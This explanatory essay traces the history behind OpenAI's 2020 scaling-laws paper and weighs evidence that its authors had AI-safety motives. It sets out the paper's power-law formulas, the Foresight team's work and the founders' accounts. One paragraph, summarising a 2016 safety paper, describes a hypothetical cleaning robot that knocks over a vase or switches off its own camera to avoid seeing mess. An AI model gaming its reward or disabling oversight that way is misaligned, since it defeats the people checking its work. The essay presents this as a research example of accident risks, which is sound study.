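# Why OpenAI Studied Neural Scaling Laws: The Safety Motives Behind the 2020 Paper

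## What the 2020 paper was, who wrote it, and what would show a safety motive

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to the resources used to build it. In January 2020, ten researchers at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, published the best-known set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They reported that a language model's errors shrink along a smooth curve with increases in model size, the amount of training text, and the computing power used for training. They also worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power, and concluded that most of any increase in computing power should go into larger models.

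Any company building language models could read that conclusion as advice on where to spend its money. But several of the authors, who later founded the rival company Anthropic, have since described the work as part of an effort to make AI safe. They say they wanted to forecast how capable AI systems would become and to get people to take the risks seriously. Whether concern about AI's dangers did lead to the work depends on what a handful of people had in mind in 2019, and the evidence on that is uneven.

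### Loss, parameters, compute and power laws

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in a passage cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a computer compares these predictions with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token becomes a little more probable. Those adjustable numbers are the parameters, and their count is the model's size. (Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, because the trends come out cleaner without them.)

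The loss is the model's average prediction error, and lower is better. For a single token, it equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Loss measures only prediction, so a low loss does not directly show whether a model can write working software or give dangerous advice.

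Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.9:

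| Parameters | Loss | Number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.00 | about 148 |
| 10 million | 4.50 | about 90 |
| 100 million | 4.05 | about 57 |
| 1 billion | 3.65 | about 38 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.50, the second by 0.45, and the third by about 0.40, even though each adds more parameters than the last. But the four points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so a researcher who had trained only the three smaller models could extend the line and predict the loss of the largest before anyone paid to train it. The prediction assumes that the line continues, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that their trends must flatten eventually.

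A person worried about AI could use such a line to estimate how soon much stronger models might arrive, and a manager could use it to justify buying more computers. Its usefulness to either is therefore poor evidence of why anyone made the measurement.

### The authors

A note on the paper's first page lists who did what. Four of the authors wrote optimised code for the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

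| Author | Stated contribution | Co-founder of Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Led the research, with McCandlish | Yes |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the research, with Kaplan | Yes |
| Tom Henighan | Experiments with LSTMs, an older network design | No |
| Tom Brown | Optimised Transformer code | Yes |
| Benjamin Chess | Text datasets | No |
| Rewon Child | Optimised Transformer code | No |
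| Scott Gray | Optimised Transformer code | No |
| Alec Radford | Optimised Transformer code and text datasets | No |
| Jeffrey Wu | Text datasets | No |
| Dario Amodei | Guidance throughout the project | Yes |

Sources differ on who counts as a founder of Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, names the seven people who will decide how the company's controlling share votes: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Brown, Jack Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, adds an eighth, Benjamin Mann. Anthropic's share prospectus leaves Mann out of the founder group, although a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder. Mann did not write the 2020 paper, so both lists include four of its authors. Daniela Amodei, Clark and Olah did not write it either,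 though the authors thank Clark and Olah for discussions and comments on drafts.

The other six authors were not founders of Anthropic. Henighan joined early as an employee, though, so the list of founders slightly understates how many of the group made the move. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart from the news site The Information, all seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, the same year the paper appeared.

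The two people who led the research and the senior colleague who guided it all became founders of Anthropic. They are the best witnesses to why the project existed, since they presumably chose the question, but they also have more to gain than the other authors from a particular account of its motives. Most of the others worked on software, data and supporting experiments, and a person can do that work well without sharing, or even hearing, the reasons for the project.

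### OpenAI in 2019

The researchers did most of this work while OpenAI was changing its corporate structure. It had begun in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated aim was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. In March 2019 its leaders set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The leaders gave the cost of large-scale computing as a main reason for the change. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

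OpenAI was about to spend that much on computing, so it had an ordinary business reason to want to know how much computing improves models. It also had several teams working on safety, including one named Foresight that measured and predicted trends in machine learning. A project on how models improve with scale could have been part of either the business or the safety work.

Job titles don't establish whether the paper had a safety motive. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left, and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. Dario had a long-standing interest in AI risk, but a vice president of research is involved in many kinds of projects, so his name on a paper does not by itself make it safety work.

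### Motive, use and effect

The motive, use and effect of the research can differ, but arguments about the paper often confuse them. The motive is why people did the work. The use is what OpenAI and others did with the results, such as deciding how large to make the next model. The effect is what changed in the world because the results existed, which may have been more investment and a faster race, earlier warning of what was coming, or both.

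Later events don't show why the researchers studied scaling laws, so critics are wrong to infer bad faith from the race that followed, as are defenders who infer good faith from later safety work. A person can measure something out of sincere concern for safety and still speed up the development that worried them, because their employer uses the measurement to plan a product. If scaling laws turned out to help governments prepare for powerful AI, that would be a point in favour of the research, but it would not show what Kaplan or McCandlish was thinking in 2019.

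It also matters whose motive we mean. Ten people wrote the paper, and a company paid for it. Kaplan might have had one reason to ask the question, Amodei another to encourage it, and OpenAI's management a third to provide the computers. Each could also have had several reasons. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University as well as a researcher at OpenAI, and curiosity alone might have drawn him to the subject. In their closing discussion, Kaplan and colleagues compare their relations to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its individual molecules. An engineer would have wanted the same curves to help decide how large to make the next model.

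Evidence for a safety motive therefore has to be less likely to exist if curiosity and engineering were the only motives. A memo from 2018 or 2019 in which one of the authors connected measuring trends to preparing for dangerous systems would qualify. So would a decision that put OpenAI at a disadvantage, such as holding back a useful result because rivals might exploit it. A later remark that forecasting helps safety is much weaker evidence, because people who did the work for other reasons could sincerely make it.

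### Which evidence should count most

Statements from the time deserve the most weight, especially those the authors made before they knew how the research would turn out. In 2018 nobody had a reputation for discovering scaling laws to defend. These statements are not free of self-interest, since OpenAI was recruiting people who cared about safety and had presented itself from the start as a responsible organisation. But the success of later models and the split that produced Anthropic cannot have influenced them.

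The next kind of evidence is the team's place in the organisation. Where a company puts a group, whom the group reports to and what the company promises in job advertisements are on record and hard to change afterwards. But a team that its company counts under safety may spend its days on capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. In that case, the label shows more about how the company chose to describe the work than about why anyone did it.

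The paper's own text ranks below both as evidence, even though it is the one document that all ten authors put their names to. Technical papers in machine learning report what was measured and how, and seldom explain what the researchers hoped the work would do for the world. The lack of a passage about risk is therefore only mild evidence against a safety motive, though including one would have been good evidence for it. OpenAI posted the abstract and list of authors on its website on 23 January 2020, under the label "Publication", and that page also describes the findings without giving a reason for seeking them. The acknowledgements are an ambiguous hint, because authors thank whoever read the draft. Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, both known for work on AI risk, but also Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a leading believer in larger models.

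Later recollections come fourth. They are valuable because only the people involved can report their own reasons, but hindsight can distort them. Someone who now runs a company built on scaling and thinks about AI risk every day may sincerely remember the two as more closely connected in 2019 than they were.

Outside reporting ranks last when journalists only repeat what the founders told them, because it is secondhand and adds no new witness. A reporter who has obtained documents from 2019, or interviewed colleagues with a different view, can supply better evidence than any of the founders' own interviews. That reporting should get as much weight as the document or witness behind it.

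The founders' recollections also need this checking for a commercial reason. Anthropic presents safety as central to its identity. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, the company says its legal form fits its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. According to the same page, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to shareholders generally. Four of the co-founders also co-wrote the scaling paper. An account in which they studied scaling for the sake of safety supports the company's reputation and answers the awkward charge that people who warn about a race helped to start it.

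Critics now dispute that reputation. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (November 2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined other signatories in challenging the gap they see between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct, in particular its attempt to build AI that improves itself. The complaint is about what Anthropic is doing in 2026, so it isn't evidence of what its founders wanted seven years earlier, though it does show how much now depends on whether people believe them.

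Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei have an interest in the answer, but they may still be describing their reasons accurately. Their accounts should carry more weight where a document from 2019 or before agrees with them. Co-authors who never worked for Anthropic could provide another check, since they have no stake in its reputation, though an engineer who joined the project to speed up the training code may not know why it began.

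## 2014 to 2019: from a hunch about compute to a forecasting team among the safety teams

### Speech recognition at Baidu

The work that led to the scaling paper began as an effort to build a better speech recognition product. In late 2014, Dario Amodei joined a research group led by Andrew Ng at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had trained in physics and biophysics and was new to AI. As he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), the group's task was to make the best speech recogniser it could, and Baidu had plenty of recordings and chips to train it on. He tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and the results improved in the same regular way each time. He called this "beginner's luck". He thought a young academic would have been under pressure to invent something clever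 instead.

The group published its measurements in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), with Amodei as the first-named author. The researchers trained one network design, with 68 million parameters, on random samples of their English recordings and counted how many words it got wrong:

| Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% |

They described the trend as a power law in which ten times as much data cuts the error by about 40%. Their figures fit that description loosely, since the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%. They also found that the error kept falling as the networks grew to 100 million parameters, the largest size they tried.

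Amodei later said of this work, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024). But the 2015 paper shows that his team had already plotted error against data and called the curve a power law. Neither the paper's results nor his recollections give any reason for the experiments beyond better speech recognition. He told Patel that he had read some of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, years before, when he thought powerful AI was a long way off.

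Amodei told a16z, a venture capital firm, that after Baidu he spent a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then joined OpenAI. Baidu's researchers continued without him. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same kind of curve in four areas of machine learning. They divided each training set into nested subsets, each roughly twice the size of the one before, that spanned two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model that made the fewest errors on held-out data. The project ran on many graphics chips and used the equivalent of about 50 years of computing time on one chip.

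The error followed a power law in every area. The exponent gives the steepness of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the last column below shows what it implies.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | 26% |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 50% |
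| Classifying images | −0.309 | 51% |

Word prediction improved most slowly as the models were given more data. At that rate, halving the error would take about 36,000 times as much text, while halving the error in image classification would take a little under ten times as many images. Existing theory predicted much faster improvement, with exponents of −0.5 or −1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain the difference.

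They also found that a better network design lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. If that held generally, a clever design would reduce error once, while adding data and computing power would keep reducing it, which is close to what Amodei had come to believe. The evidence was limited, though. The researchers trained the word models on at most 40% of one standard collection of text, and the largest models often ran out of memory. On the biggest training sets, the error also tended to drift above the line until the researchers adjusted settings such as the number of examples processed at once.

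Hestness and colleagues said they wanted these curves because a company could use them to estimate what a given accuracy would cost, decide whether to collect more data, and design chips. They wrote about better products and user adoption but did not mention AI risk. Academics were interested too. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), published four months before OpenAI's paper, another group listed several earlier reports of power laws and complained that nobody had an efficient way to find the model settings that would achieve them.

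People with no evident concern about AI risk were already measuring how error falls with scale, so OpenAI's choice of the same subject is not evidence of a safety motive.

### A safety paper and a theory of progress

Amodei had written about safety before the scaling work. In June 2016, while he was at Google Brain, he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Olah and other colleagues. The paper set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess, or switch off its own camera because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. People may be able to check its work only occasionally. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, or take habits that were safe in an office into a factory where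 they are dangerous.

Some of Anthropic's co-founders have since described the paper as partly an effort to build a consensus that safety was a real problem, and its introduction fits that description. Amodei and colleagues observed that much public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, and argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking such scenarios. They wanted problems that a machine-learning researcher could start experimenting on immediately. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which also made it harder to dismiss the subject as one group's obsession.

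The paper shows that Amodei took AI risk seriously, and said so publicly, more than three years before the scaling results. He and his co-authors expected their five problems to matter more as AI became more capable and autonomous, which is a reason to care how quickly that would happen. But they did not propose to forecast it, and the paper does not show that Amodei thought measuring progress would help.

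Amodei's own theory of progress came a year or two later, in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Its claim was that clever new methods matter far less than researchers think, and that only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of raw computing power
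- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale
- two technical conditions, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the network stable

Amodei meant the hypothesis in the document to cover all of OpenAI's work at the time, not just language models. That work also included robotics and Dota 2, a team-based video game.

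The document's date is a little uncertain. Amodei says he has held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have written the document that summer, or in 2017 while his colleague Alec Radford was still developing the model. Either way, he wrote it well before the scaling paper.

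As Amodei describes it, the document was about what makes AI systems work, and an engineer could have used it as a recipe. It also made forecasting look possible. If progress depended mainly on computing power and data, rather than on insights whose timing nobody could predict, a forecaster could measure how fast those inputs were growing and extrapolate.

His recollections differ on how sure he was. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he "really got conviction" somewhere between 2014 and 2017. But he told a16z that the moment came with GPT-2, in 2019, and he told Patel that when he first saw the scaling that year, he gave it about a 50% chance of leading where he thought it might. The later date better explains the research, because someone who sees an even chance that AI is about to become very powerful has a strong reason to measure the trend carefully, whether the prospect frightens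 or excites him.

### From counting compute to asking what could limit it

OpenAI published its first such measurement, "AI and Compute", in 2018. Amodei, Danny Hernandez and four colleagues estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or roughly tenfold each year, and had grown about 300,000-fold in total. Part of the growth came from companies spending more. The rest depended on how far engineers could split one training run across many chips, and nobody knew what the limit was.

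In December 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Amodei offered a way to estimate the limit. They described it in a technical paper and in a summary for a wider audience, OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018).

Their question concerns how neural networks learn. A computer runs the network on a batch of examples and works out the gradient, the direction in which to adjust all the parameters to reduce the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, then starts again with a new batch. Many chips can share the examples in one batch, so larger batches let a company use more chips at once. But the steps have to happen one after another, so if larger batches stop helping, buying more chips no longer makes training faster.

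Larger batches help because a gradient from a few examples is only a rough estimate. The true gradient is the average over all the data, and any small sample will point somewhat away from it. The gradient noise scale compares the size of that error with the size of the true gradient:

B_noise = E[|G − G_true|²] / |G_true|²

Here G is the gradient from a single example, G_true is the true gradient, and E is the average over examples. The numerator measures how much the gradients vary between examples, and the denominator measures how strongly they point in a common direction. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the squared error by B, so the relative squared error of a batch is B_noise / B.

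In McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, the authors derive what this means for the speed of learning. A step along the gradient lowers the loss, but too long a step overshoots, and noise makes overshooting more likely. With the best step length for each batch size, the expected improvement from one step is

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from a step along the true gradient. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. A batch of 100 examples then achieves 9% of the greatest possible improvement per step, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. Going from 100 to 1,000 makes each step more than five times as useful, which is nearly worth ten times the computation. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 makes each step only 9% more useful, and wastes most of the extra work. The noise scale marks the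 bend between these two regimes, and so predicts roughly the largest batch worth using.

The full derivation also accounts for the curvature of the loss, which can differ by direction. The simple formula above is exact only if the curvature is the same in every direction, which McCandlish and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption. They mostly used the simple formula anyway, because it takes almost no extra computation during an ordinary training run and usually gives a similar answer.

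The same reasoning produces a trade-off between time and total computation over a whole training run:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen level of performance, and E (here a count, not an average) is the number of examples processed. S_min and E_min are their smallest possible values. The researchers call E_min / S_min the critical batch size. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. They expected the noise scale, averaged over training, to be close to the critical batch size.

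To test that, they trained models at many batch sizes, tuning the step length for each, and recorded how many steps and examples each run needed to reach a series of targets. They fitted the trade-off curve to those results to get the critical batch size, then compared it with the noise scale, which they could measure in a single run.

| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 200 images | 900 |
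| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 500 images | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 900 images | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 15,000 images | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and redraws SVHN images | 40 images | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder, a version with added randomness | 200 images | 10 |
| Billion Word, text prediction | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 |
| Seven Atari games | 400 to 8,000 frames | 1,000 to 20,000 |
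| Dota 2, one player against one | 3,000,000 frames | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | over 8,000,000 frames (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The predictions are rough. The noise scale was 20 times too small for both autoencoders and ten times too small for one-against-one Dota. A full test of the five-player game would have taken too much compute, so the researchers treated the batch size used by OpenAI's Dota team as a lower bound. Still, the critical batch sizes range from tens to millions, and the noise scale predicts the right order of magnitude for most tasks. That could save an engineer a lot of trial and error in finding a good batch size.

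The pattern across tasks mattered more for forecasting. Harder tasks had larger noise scales, and the noise scale typically grew tenfold or more during a training run as the model improved. Larger text models also reached higher noise scales, but only because they reached a lower loss. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei concluded that future systems could probably use even larger batches, because they would be more capable and work on harder problems. If so, companies could keep adding chips, and the growth in computing power that "AI and Compute" had described could continue.

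### What the authors wrote about safety in December 2018

The three authors ended their summary for OpenAI with the implications of their result. They wrote that splitting training across more chips affects how quickly AI can advance, because faster training makes more powerful models possible and lets researchers try out ideas sooner. They presented their result as a step towards understanding the less predictable of the two causes of the three-and-a-half-month doubling in training compute. Because this growth seemed to have a predictable basis, they thought AI capabilities might increase rapidly within a few years. This, they wrote, "emphasizes the urgency of research into making sure such systems are safe" and that people use them responsibly. They said a central challenge for AI policy was learning how to use such measures to predict what future systems would be like, and designing policies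 with that knowledge. They added that OpenAI would continue with analyses that give "foresight" about AI, and would act on the problems those analyses raised.

This is the clearest statement of a safety motive from before the 2020 paper. Anthropic's founders later made the same argument, that measuring trends lets people see powerful AI coming and prepare for it. The three people who mattered most to the scaling project published this statement 13 months before the results that made scaling laws famous.

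The passage is limited evidence of the researchers' motives. It describes what follows from the result, which is not quite the same as why they looked for it. It also appeared on a company website, and one of the two editors was Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work and may have had a hand in the paragraph on policy. The researchers opened the same summary by saying, with no sign of worry, that larger batches could remove "one potential limit to further growth of AI systems". They also advertised the practical advantage for anyone training new models.

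McCandlish and colleagues gave their technical readers a different reason. They wrote that a "big-picture motivation" was "to better understand the scaling of learning with computational and data resources", and cited Hestness and colleagues as having addressed the same question. Their discussion of the results does not mention safety. Hestness had commented on a draft, which directly connected Baidu's commercial research to OpenAI's. But the acknowledgements begin with thanks to Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, "for initial ideas and discussions about this project". His early role suggests that people working on safety were interested in the project from the beginning, though he could have contributed a purely mathematical idea.

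The two explanations are compatible. In 2018 the same three people left safety out of their technical discussion while stressing it in public, so the absence of safety from a technical paper is weak evidence about why it was written.

### The Foresight team

The fullest contemporaneous description of Foresight, OpenAI's forecasting team, is in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers. Hernandez was a research scientist on the team. The interviewer, Arden Koehler, introduced Foresight as "one of the safety teams", and Hernandez also described it as one, along with three others. The Reflection team, under Christiano, worked on training AI systems from human feedback, which would give OpenAI's safety staff a separate reason to want larger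 models. The Clarity team tried to see what was happening inside neural networks, and another team studied how a system could explore its surroundings without doing damage.

Hernandez credited Foresight with four pieces of work: "AI and Compute", a study of how much less computing power AI needed as methods improved, "How AI Training Scales", and the 2020 scaling paper. A member of the team was therefore counting the scaling paper as a safety team's work in May 2020, four months after its publication. Hernandez later worked at Anthropic, according to Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), but he wasn't defending the company in May 2020, because the split that produced it hadn't happened yet.

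But Hernandez was speaking to an audience that cares about AI risk, and his account of the team's work is consistent with other motives. Foresight tried "to understand the science underlying machine learning" and its large-scale trends. He said the team was mostly former physicists, and that physicists just want to understand things. In his view, most machine-learning research aimed for the best score on some test, which is useful commercially but teaches people less. When he described the scaling paper, he talked about models getting smoothly better as they grew and how the method could help measure progress, but he did not mention danger.

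Foresight meant its findings for policymakers, researchers choosing what to work on, people deciding whether to go into AI, and people in industry. Clark had been arguing that governments should measure AI progress themselves, and Foresight tried to produce examples they could copy. Its members also answered the policy team's technical questions. Hernandez doubted that a government would soon take on this kind of research, so OpenAI would do it and hand over the results.

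At the end of the 2018 summary, OpenAI invited applications from anyone who wanted to study the "Science of AI" and make the training of neural networks "more data-driven". This read like an advertisement for a scientific or engineering job, and it didn't mention safety. In 2020 Foresight was looking for research engineers who could build the software to run many experiments quickly. Hernandez's own job never had a description. He got to know someone at OpenAI, talked to them more and more often, and eventually started doing the work with that person as his manager. A team that grew this way reflects what its members wanted to do at least as much as any plan by OpenAI's management, so its place among the safety teams is better evidence of the researchers' motives than of the company's.

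Some of those members had connections to the small community that worried about AI risk. Hernandez had earlier advised Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, on making forecasts. He said that his friend Tom Brown, a co-author of the scaling paper, had persuaded him long before to read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Tom Henighan, another co-author and a physicist on the team, became excited about applying to OpenAI after listening to an 80,000 Hours podcast. These connections don't prove what the members were thinking when they trained language models in 2019, but so many would be an odd coincidence in a group assembled purely to make models more powerful.

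Koehler also asked whether people at OpenAI thought of safety as separate from making AI more capable. Hernandez first spoke about his own team, saying that being able to predict better "both puts you into a safer space and a more capable space". He thought what mattered was how much effort an organisation put into each aim, and that people motivated by making things go well were more likely to succeed at it.

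The first half of that answer is more convincing than the second. The same forecast can serve both caution and growth, but a company that already trains large models can use it immediately, while a government that hasn't yet learned to measure AI progress can't. Publishing the forecast doesn't close that gap, even if the forecaster means well.

Hernandez had met a version of this objection before. Later in the interview, Koehler worried that people who went into AI hardware for safety reasons would have to speed up progress to gain any influence, leaving less time for safety research. Hernandez replied that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He agreed that a world able to coordinate on slowing AI down "sounds amazing", but it seemed so far away that he generally didn't consider it. So at least one member of Foresight knew that work like his might hasten what worried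 him.

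## January 2020: what the paper measured and what it left unsaid

For the scaling paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models that differed in size, data, shape or length of training, and compared their losses. The smallest Transformer had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The researchers were therefore studying a kind of model OpenAI already had, not trying to build a stronger one.

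The researchers trained the models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. It contained about 20 million documents, totaling 23 billion tokens. The researchers also used smaller samples, down to 22 million tokens, to see what happens when text is scarce. In a standard run, they adjusted a model's parameters 250,000 times, using about half a million tokens each time, which amounts to nearly six passes through the full collection.

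The researchers measured the loss on 660 million tokens held out from training. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a broader sample of the web. The loss on those texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on WebText2, so the trends were not limited to pages that Reddit users like.

### Three power laws and a joint formula

The loss followed a power law whenever only one resource was holding the model back. If a model has plenty of text and training, so that only its number of parameters N limits it, the loss is

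L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

If a large model has only D tokens to learn from, and the researchers stop training once the loss on held-out text stops falling, it is

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

And if they have a budget of C petaflop/s-days, and divide it between model size and training in the best way, it is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The large constants depend on how the researchers cut text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents show how quickly each resource pays off:

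| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, optimally used | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase in compute has to cover both a larger model and its training. The three laws held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little more than two in data.

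In practice a model can be short of parameters and text at once, so Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

The formula reduces to the law for parameters when text is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for data when the model is unlimited, because the first term does. The researchers refitted all four constants and got slightly different values: α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13.

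For a model with a billion parameters, this formula gives a loss of 2.32 with unlimited text, 2.37 with 22 billion tokens and 2.62 with 2.2 billion. Making the model ten times larger would cut the loss by 16% with unlimited text. With only 2.2 billion tokens, it would cut the loss by about 3%, from 2.62 to 2.55, because the shortage of text accounts for most of the error. To avoid this, a developer has to increase the data as the model grows, but more slowly, in proportion to N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text.

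### How to spend a fixed amount of compute

The joint formula shows how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training text at the expense of text in general. A developer with a limited budget has a different problem. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A training run therefore costs roughly

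C ≈ 6 × N × (tokens processed)

with C counted here in single operations. On a fixed budget, doubling the model halves the number of tokens it can process. To find the best compromise, the researchers fitted another formula to the course of training:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of training steps, adjusted to the number a run with very large batches would have needed, and S_c is about 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely, and the second is the loss that further training would remove. A larger model makes the first term smaller, but on a fixed budget it gets fewer training steps, which makes the second term larger.

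The total is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so the developer should stop training while the loss is still about 10% above where it would end up. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually trained to within about 2%. Compared with that, the efficient run reaches the same loss with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger and about one-eighth as many steps.

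The team's 2018 work on batch sizes supplied the last piece. The critical batch size grows as the loss falls, so a developer can put most of any extra tokens into larger batches, which many chips can process at once, and hardly needs more steps. As the budget grows, the best values grow as follows:

- model size as C^0.73
- batch size as C^0.24
- number of steps as C^0.03

The number of tokens processed is the batch size times the number of steps, so data grows as C^0.27. The researchers found the 0.73 exponent for model size by looking for the best model at each compute budget. They also calculated it from their formulas and got 0.71, which is reassuringly close.

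Suppose a developer has ten times more compute than before. The model should then become 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times larger, and the data should grow by 10^0.27, or about 1.9 times. The two factors multiply to ten, as they must if the developer spends the whole budget. The loss falls to 10^−0.050, or 89%, of its earlier value, a drop of about 11%. The paper's fitted constants turn these ratios into amounts:

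| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 |

The compute figures are for runs with very small batches, and training at the critical batch size would take twice as much. Moving from the first row to the second is like narrowing the next token from 14 equally likely options to 11. Only the first row describes a model size the team had trained, and the other two are extrapolations.

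A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. OpenAI's estimate of how fast the ideal size grows with compute was less certain. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that data should grow faster than the model, the opposite of OpenAI's result, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate.

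Some of this part of the paper matters to forecasters as well as engineers. Nobody can predict what the best model trained on a given budget will achieve without knowing how a competent developer would divide that budget. But a forecaster doesn't need the table Kaplan and colleagues printed of the best model size, batch size, number of steps and amount of data for any budget, which is mainly useful to someone who intends to train the model.

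### Why the shape of the network matters for forecasting

A Transformer can be deep, with many layers, or wide, with fewer but larger ones. The researchers held the number of parameters roughly constant, varied the shape, and found that the loss changed by only a few per cent, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 narrower layers.

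Because a model's shape mattered little, a forecaster could ignore most design choices and look at a few quantities that are easy to count. OpenAI was already counting one of them, the compute used in the largest training runs. If shape had mattered a great deal, each point on the curve would have reflected how well the researchers had tuned that particular model, and predicting the performance of a model a hundred times larger would have required guessing what design engineers would choose for it.

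However, the result covers only variations on one design, the Transformer. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTMs matched the Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a model has to use more of the preceding text. A forecaster extending the trend in LSTM results in 2016 would have missed the improvement the Transformer brought in 2017.

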